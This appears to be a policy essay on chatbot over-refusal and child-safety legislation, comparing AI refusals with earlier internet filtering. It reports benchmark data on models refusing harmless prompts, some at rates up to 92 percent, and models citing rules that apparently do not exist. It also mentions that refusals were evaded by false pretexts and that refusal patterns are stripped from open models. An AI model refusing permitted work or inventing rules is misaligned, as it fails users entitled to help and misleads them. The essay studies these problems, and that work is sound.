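In February 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared the rules of six leading chatbots and tested how they handled controversial but lawful speech. The researchers, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, used 268 prompts, according to FIRE, an American free-speech group. They asked for the main arguments behind disputed claims, such as that transgender women should not play in women's tournaments, and for Facebook posts on both sides. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts, according to the summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's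 *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. The chatbots also often argued one side of a question but refused to argue the other.

The think tank blamed broad and vague company rules. *That Violates My Policies* (2025), from The Future of Free Speech, recounts that some models had become more open when the think tank updated the work in April 2025. It also extended the comparison to eight companies and the laws of six jurisdictions. Its prompts deal with bitterly contested subjects, so they show more about political debate than about what a typical user encounters.

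Other researchers measure over-refusal with sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Two early sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, became standard. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on these and several newer sets. An answer counted as a refusal only if two other AI models agreed that it was one. The middle columns of the table show the refusals that the models wrote themselves. The last column shows the prompts that a separate classifier blocked on Claude Opus 5, the only model where this happened often.

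| Test set | Harmless prompts | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Stopped by classifier (Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% | 13.0% |

Over-refusal of simple prompts has clearly fallen, and current models almost always answer them. Some of that improvement may be superficial, because XSTest has been public for years and developers can train their models on similar questions. Models still refuse many prompts in the harder sets, but those sets are newer, so it is difficult to say whether models have improved on such requests.

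The rates in the last two rows are higher than users would see in ordinary use, because researchers choose these prompts because models tend to refuse them. If one request in 1,000 resembled those in OR-Bench-Hard and a model refused a fifth of them, it would wrongly refuse one request in 5,000. Few users would notice, but a service with a billion requests a day would refuse 200,000 harmless ones.

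Opus 5 looks much better if one counts only the refusals it wrote. It refused 6.2 percent of the prompts on OR-Bench-Hard, the lowest rate of the six, but the classifier stopped almost three times as many. A company could therefore report that its model had become more permissive while a classifier in front of it had become stricter.

Speech adds another source of error. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept audio and found over-refusal rates as high as 66 percent, for Gemini 2.5. Adding a written description of the background lowered the rate for every model, so the models had apparently been using context poorly.

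Some of the heaviest over-refusal concerns biological research rather than children. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92 percent of the benign prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42 percent, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost none. The percentages are rough because there were only 12 benign prompts, each asked five times, but the difference is very large. The likeliest explanation is that Anthropic worries more about biological weapons than the other developers do.

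Stronger protection does not necessarily bring more over-refusal, though critics of child-safety laws often assume it must. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. The Indian model Airavata refused 41 percent of the harmless prompts and still complied with 12 percent of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, had rates below 1 percent for both. These were mostly small and fairly old models, and the tests concentrated on hateful and toxic language. Still, a filter can evidently make many mistakes of both kinds, and a careful developer can reduce both.

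### Sexual health, suicide and LGBT topics

Chatbots have mostly answered questions about sexual health well. *A Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Platforms* (Muluk, 2025) put 30 common questions about birth control, including emergency contraception, to ChatGPT and Gemini and rated the answers of both as high quality. In *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information*, the researchers posed as a gay man recovering from prostate cancer, and all four chatbots they tried addressed his questions in inclusive language. But in *Quality of Chatbot Responses to the Most Popular Questions Regarding Erectile Dysfunction*, an older version of Gemini left some questions unanswered.

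These studies concerned ordinary adult use, so they reveal little about what a restricted version would give the 15-year-old. Some American women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) preferred chatbots to doctors for reproductive health, but worried that the systems might withhold information about abortion or contraception in certain states. The study did not measure refusals.

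Requests about suicide are harder to filter because the same words can come from a student writing an essay or from someone in danger. Associated Press' *Study says AI chatbots need to fix suicide response* (2025) describes a test of three chatbots that generally declined the riskiest questions, such as requests for specific instructions. Gemini often declined even to give statistics. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate easily got around ChatGPT's refusals by falsely claiming that the information was for a presentation or a friend. An honest student can therefore be refused while a child who lies about the reason for asking gets an answer.

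The evidence on LGBT topics is troubling but indirect. Stranisci and colleagues tested four training-data filters and three guardrail classifiers, which check requests and answers, on sentences from the web. All three classifiers and the filter that uses a list of sexual words flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of people who are not transgender. Two students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91 percent of those a classifier had flagged.

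Both figures probably overstate the problem for chatbot users. The comparison covers only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, and the researchers deliberately gave the students many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Web text about transgender people may also include more pornography. Yet the classifiers' decisions tended to match those of the sexual-word list, which suggests that they rely partly on vocabulary. Al Hasan and Biswas describe the same weakness in a chatbot. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 refused to respond in case doing so seemed discriminatory.

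Tint's *Guardrails, not Guidance*, which studied models that are now old, found that LGBT slang in prompts led to more negative emotion in the answers, while prompts that assumed everyone was straight could lead to neutral or corrective replies. A test that counts only refusals would miss both effects.

### Refusals that a law requires and refusals that companies choose

The law required hardly any of these refusals. A company must not let its model produce sexual images of children, but OpenAI's rulebook also forbids written sexual stories about fictional minors, which American law bans only if they are obscene. OpenAI chose to limit gore and adult erotica. No American law requires a chatbot to refuse a question about contraception, and a Colorado law expressly protects access to such information. When Jordan ran the tests in August 2026, California's first chatbot law was in force, but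 the much stricter bills in California and New York were still unsigned.

Companies refuse many requests to avoid lawsuits, which puts these refusals between a legal duty and a free choice. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction in September 2025, three weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. Like Craigslist when it closed its personal ads, OpenAI was reacting to a legal risk that no court had yet assessed. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* has since urged lawmakers to make every provider adopt age assurance and safety policies for under-18s, which OpenAI already has. That could protect children on services that do less, but it would also make smaller rivals pay costs that OpenAI has already paid.

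The 2025 rulebook included a promise to tell users, in each affected answer, what kind of information a local law had forced the model to leave out and why. Users need these notices because a model's own explanation can be wrong. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, tested models from five companies and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. When the Board asked for a flyer for protests against the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce content that violated the country's law against insulting the monarchy. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) also reports that models sometimes cited explicit rules that did not seem to exist.

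A refusal that mentions a law is weak evidence that the law caused it. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies might have weighed their legal risks.

### How to tell whether a law increased refusals for adults

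Good evidence of a law's effect on refusals would come from sending the same lawful prompts through adult accounts before and after the law took effect, in places with and without it. Suppose the refusal rate in New York rose from 4 to 9 percent after January 1, 2027, while the rate in Ohio rose from 4 to 6 percent. The best estimate of the law's effect would be three percentage points, because two of New York's five points would probably have come anyway from changes to the model.

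The comparison fails if a company applies New York's rules to the whole country. Refusals would rise equally in both states, so the law would appear to have no effect even though it had reached every American. Researchers would have to compare against another country or use company records that link a new rule to the statute. They would also need to test the consumer app, because software that connects directly to a model can bypass age prediction and the teenage settings.

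Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests several models and a moderation classifier that OpenAI offers to developers on more than 400 social issues. These tests can show when refusals change. To attribute a change to a child-safety law, researchers would also need accounts in several places and a measurement from before the law took effect, which for New York means before the end of 2026.

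### How a model filter differs from a blocking list

Critics of Australian and Finnish blocking examined leaked or reconstructed lists and found entries that did not belong on them. A trained model contains no such list. Its tendency to refuse is spread across billions of numbers, and outsiders can study it only by asking the model many questions. A classifier with a written policy can be easier to inspect than the British blocking list was, but only if the company publishes the policy it actually uses. OpenAI says that the policies it released for developers leave out some of its internal ones.

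Users often get no notice either. A person who reaches a blocked website at least knows that the page did not open, even if the provider shows a fake error message. The novelist whose stabbing scene comes back without blood may think that the model writes badly. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can appeal with a selfie, but users can seldom formally appeal a single refusal. They can rephrase the request and add context, which takes seconds and sometimes works. Repeating the request unchanged usually fails, and when Jordan resubmitted harmless prompts that had been refused, most were refused again.

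But a model can judge context, unlike a list of addresses or image fingerprints. It can explain a missed pill to the girl without writing erotica for her, whereas the American school filters often blocked the whole page. It can discuss an extremist leaflet with a historian and refuse to write a new one. If developers use this ability well, a model filter should remove much less lawful material than the older systems did.

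Open-weight models limit what any of these filters can achieve. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer faces no age prediction, no outside classifier and no alert to parents. The refusals learned in training remain, but some models refuse little. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, a small DeepSeek model refused 0.26 percent of the harmless prompts and complied with 30 percent of the harmful ones. Users can also remove the refusals. Researchers showed in 2024 that refusal in many open models depends largely on one pattern of internal activity, and hobbyists now share versions that lack it. Only the selection of training data is harder to reverse, because the user has to teach the model the missing material.

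A novelist or a determined 15-year-old with a good laptop can therefore avoid nearly every filter described here. Most people will probably keep using the large commercial apps, which are easier to use and more capable. As with the British blocking system, the filters mainly affect people who do not try to get round them. A legislature that wanted to stop people from getting round them would have to regulate software that may have no operator to fine.

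## Whether the comparison with generative AI holds

Critics of the new AI laws reason mostly from the history of filters, scanning and age checks. Set out in steps, their argument is this:

1. Earlier child-protection measures for the internet expanded.
2. The causes are known. Extending an existing system was cheap, companies risked punishment for leaving material up but not for removing it, and politicians tightened weak rules once people got round them.
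3. The same causes are present in the AI rules of 2025 and 2026.
4. So the AI rules will probably expand too.

As it stands, the argument would also predict expansion in cases where it did not happen. The causes of expansion can be present for years without producing it. New Zealand's government, for example, already had a working filter for abuse images and wanted the power to block other material, but Parliament refused. Anyone who predicts that AI rules will expand therefore also has to show that nothing similar will stop them.

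### The case that AI rules will expand

Digital-rights groups think this prediction has already come true once. Legislators used to insist that age checks would only keep minors away from adult content. EFF says it warned them that once a government had the legal authority and equipment to verify ages, it would apply them to "broader and broader categories of lawful speech". In June 2026, EFF listed seven states, including California and Massachusetts, that were leading a push to ban young people from social media. In much of America, restrictions did spread from adult content to social media in that order, though not in Utah.

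A Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, links child-protection law to generative AI more directly. Since the late 1990s the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) has required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The bill would apply the same kind of consent to older teenagers who use chatbots, according to EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026). It borrows this mechanism from COPPA, much as Senator Exon's amendment borrowed from the telephone rules. But COPPA's own age limit has not changed in nearly three decades. The law's main side effect was that many companies barred children under 13 altogether because consent was so awkward to collect.

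In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance used to convict a bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a seller who is responsible for every book in the shop will stock fewer books, and the public will lose access to lawful ones. Barthold argues that vague duties on AI companies would have the same effect. He also compares a state-controlled language model to a Soviet library whose histories the authorities keep replacing, except that a model "can be rewritten quickly, silently, and at scale".

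The bookshop is the better comparison. No American chatbot law lets officials dictate a model's account of history, though China's draft rules come close. Barthold also expects the alarm about AI to look overblown in time, as earlier alarms did, but it is too early to tell. He would allow some rules, and thinks a ban on persuading a minor to commit suicide could survive strict scrutiny.

The GUARD Act, the Senate bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors, mentions age verification in its full name, the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act. Some critics still suspect a hidden purpose. Fight for the Future's *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026) attacks the bill on behalf of a coalition of more than 90 groups, but the comparison in its title doesn't fit because the bill doesn't conceal the age checks.

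### The case for regulating anyway

Supporters of regulation reply that a website mostly carries what other people have written, whereas a chatbot's words come from a product that a company designed, tested and sold. *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, a Common Sense Media report (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), states that "Chatbots are products, not people." On this view, requiring a company to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm is like requiring a toy maker to remove a part that chokes children, and has little in common with blocking a stranger's web page.

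In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds that chatbots are not public forums. The Supreme Court protected access to social media because people use it to argue with their neighbours and petition their representatives. A person talking to a chatbot is addressing nobody, and Thayer says a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary is. He would make every user open an account and prove their age, by analogy with the old rule that swimming pool owners must fence their pools if children might wander in.

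The diary comparison can support the other side just as well, because few people would show identification to open their own diary. Thayer answers that the right to anonymity protects people from retaliation or ostracism, which a user need not fear from a machine. But the company stores the conversation, and a hacker or a court could later expose it to people the user does fear.

Barthold and Thayer also disagree about *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Barthold thinks it applies only to sexual material that is obscene for minors, while Thayer thinks it lets states protect children online by the same ordinary means they use offline. Thayer therefore advises legislators to cover all chatbots, because courts would then probably treat the rule as content-neutral. That is reasonable legal advice, but such a law would burden nearly every adult who uses AI as soon as it took effect.

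Common Sense Media sees social media as the precedent to worry about. Facebook had existed for 17 years when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents about harm to teenagers in 2021. Congress had still passed no law to protect children from addictive feeds when Fazlullah and colleagues wrote. They conclude that "we cannot wait another 20" years. A product is certainly easier to change before a billion people depend on it, whatever the size of the harm. But laws also become hard to change, and an early law has to rely on weaker evidence.

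This argument is compatible with the forecast that AI rules will grow. Fazlullah and colleagues call the chatbot laws passed so far "incremental" and want legislatures to strengthen them. They recommend covering the "broadest net" of products, and they praise the New York bill for letting the attorney general add rules as technology changes. The two sides therefore largely agree on the forecast and disagree about whether the growth is bad. That depends largely on what the rules grow to cover. Extending a rule from suicide to eating disorders still protects children, but requiring an age check for every adult burdens people the law was never meant to protect.

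### How chatbots differ from websites

Cost is probably the most important difference. BT expected to spend about £5,000 to extend its filter to a second kind of site. A chatbot company can forbid a subject by adding a paragraph to the instructions that its model receives before each conversation, and the change can reach every user the same day. *If You Love Something, Let It Go* (Pedro, 2025), a student article in a North Carolina law journal, points out that chatbots are easier to restrict than people on social media, because developers can program them to avoid certain conversations. The ease of changing a chatbot makes new restrictions more likely than they were with any earlier system, but it also makes them easy to remove. Companies can therefore respond more readily to whatever pressure they are under, and most of the legal pressure at present is to refuse more.

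A chatbot also writes each answer for one person. When an internet provider blocks a web page, all the provider's customers lose access, and the page's owner has a reason to complain. Only the person who asked can notice that a chatbot has withheld an answer, and the answer has no owner to complain. Restrictions on chatbots could therefore spread widely before anyone objected.

A model can give a child and an adult different answers to the same question, so a rule for children need not affect adults. But the company first has to know whether a child or an adult is asking. EFF raised this objection to the Youth AI Privacy Act, a Senate bill that would protect only minors' data. EFF expects companies to respond by checking everyone's age, and would prefer a law that protects everyone's data.

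Nobody could apply the one-third threshold in most American pornography laws to a chatbot, because a chatbot has no fixed content to measure. Lueks and colleagues see a similar problem with Wikipedia. Someone could argue for restricting a few of its pages, but it is unclear whether an age check should cover only those pages or the whole encyclopedia. For a general-purpose chatbot, legislators are likely to require an age check for the whole product.

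The chatbot market is concentrated, as British broadband was when ministers could reach most of the country through meetings with a few companies. In late 2025 Common Sense Media and OpenAI filed rival ballot measures on AI and children in California. By January 2026 they had agreed on a joint measure, which they then took to the legislature instead. Such agreements can set rules for millions of people before any court has considered them. Large companies also have the resources to resist, as Apple eventually did over scanning, but regulation tends to reduce the number of small rivals. Pedro cites Justice Kagan's figure in *Paxton* of at least $40,000 for every 100,000 age checks. At that rate, checking a million users would cost at least $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford but a volunteer project could not.

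AI companies may be more exposed to product liability suits than websites are, because the protection that Section 230 gives websites fits poorly when a company's own model wrote the words. Since Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a California court has agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI. Companies will probably respond by refusing more questions about self-harm, including those a student asks for an essay. But a family that sues has to show an injury and what caused it, so companies have little reason to fear a lawsuit over contraception or a violent novel. A statute that lists forbidden outputs can restrict much more than these lawsuits would.

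Barthold is particularly worried about California's SB 243, which lets injured users sue. He expects nervous companies to make chatbots recommend crisis lines "at odd and annoying moments". That annoyance would be worth it if it saved lives. His stronger objection is that the law encourages companies to make chatbots stop talking to people in distress. He suggests requiring the referral but letting the conversation continue.

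The ability to read context should reduce overblocking, but it also makes new kinds of rules possible. Blocking lists work by web address, so they could not have enforced a ban on excessive flattery. California and New York can forbid it only because software can now judge the tone of a private conversation, which requires the software to examine that conversation.

Open-weight models give companies a commercial reason not to refuse too much, because a novelist whose requests are refused can switch to one of those models. But easy evasion has often led to calls for stricter rules. Lueks and colleagues warn that legislators who see people getting round age checks will be tempted to ban VPNs. Legislators could be tempted to ban open-weight models too.

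### Proposals that would burden adults less

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) proposes a "child flag" on phones and computers. A parent would switch it on when setting up a child's device, and the device would then signal to every app and website that the user is underage. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if the flag is on. Adults' devices would have no flag, so adults wouldn't have to prove their age. Under California's law on operating systems, by contrast, everyone who sets up an account is asked for an age.

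The flag protects only children whose parents switch it on, and a neglected child may need it most. Lueks and colleagues nevertheless reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They prefer slightly less reliable methods with far fewer side effects, because people can get round every kind of age check. They rank parental controls first and checks on the device second, but concede that this would give Google and Apple even more power.

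Barthold would allow an age check only when a user asks for something that minors have no right to see. Most adults would then never face one. But the check would come at an embarrassing moment, and it could link a person's identity to a particular sexual request unless the company used one of the more private methods.

Instead of mandating age checks, Pedro would give companies that choose to check ages immunity from lawsuits if a child gets past the check and comes to harm. This avoids some constitutional problems, but immunity from wrongful-death suits is so valuable that most companies would feel they had to check ages. The immunity would also leave families with nobody to sue. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* favours legal protection for developers who test their products, document the results and fix the risks they find. That seems better,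 because it rewards companies for making chatbots safer and requires no identification from adults.

Moderate proposals can also expand monitoring. ITIF, which opposes age checks for all users, wants Congress to make companies report suspected abuse when their chatbots act as therapists or teachers, as human therapists and teachers must. The duty might rescue some children, but it would require companies to examine many private conversations. ITIF warns that a careless definition could cover more products than necessary.

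### Which safeguards have worked

| Safeguard | Example | What it achieved | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | New Zealand's abuse-image filter | Same purpose after 16 years | Britain's abuse-image list stayed narrow too, but a judge found another use for the equipment |
| Court order | British copyright blocking | Open hearings and published reasons | More than 1,000 blocked domains by 2018, many of them out of date |
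| Published list | Danish telecoms association | Outsiders can see what providers block | European providers also blocked sites that were on no public list |
| Appeal | Internet Watch Foundation | Nobody had used it by 2018 | Site owners seldom knew of a listing |
| Expiry date | EU exemption for message scanning | Parliament obtained a clause excluding encrypted messages | The exemption came back until 2028 |
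| Independent audit | Review of NCMEC's fingerprint list | Confirmed 99.99 percent of entries | Checked accuracy, not other uses of the technology |

This evidence is weak because governments usually adopted several safeguards at once. New Zealand's filter had at least three, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. An expiry date has the clearest effect. Without one, supporters of scanning would not have needed another vote in 2026, and opponents would have had little to bargain with. A chatbot law that lapsed after three years would likewise force its sponsors to produce evidence that it had helped.

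A narrow definition helps only if the law's other provisions don't cancel its benefit. EFF complained in November 2025 that the GUARD Act could cover search summaries and customer-service bots. Legislators then limited the bill to systems that involve "emotional disclosures" from users or present a lasting character, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. EFF welcomed the change but noted that the maximum fine had risen from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, and that the bill might still cover a customer-service bot trained to recognise frustration.

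A larger fine can cancel out the effect of a narrower definition. If a company earns $10 a year from a user who might be a minor, it should turn that user away when the chance of a violation is above 1 in 10,000 under the old fine, or above 1 in 25,000 under the new one. Uncertainty about who is covered makes this worse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) notes that many bills exempt customer-service bots without specifying what happens when one starts answering general questions.

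Court orders and published lists would have to work differently for chatbots. No judge could approve billions of separate answers, but a legislature could require officials to get a court's approval before adding a new category of forbidden output. Companies could publish the categories they block, as OpenAI partly does. But publication alone achieves little, as the slow removal of Britain's out-of-date copyright blocks showed.

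People can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. The original GUARD Act gave adults no way to appeal if an age check mistook them for children. A chatbot could tell users when it is applying the teenage settings and how to challenge them.

Adam's Law requires independent audits. If the auditors count only the harmful answers that reach children, a company can improve its score by having its chatbot refuse more questions. To detect this, the auditors would also need to ask the chatbot lawful questions about sex, drugs and suicide, and record how many it declines to answer.
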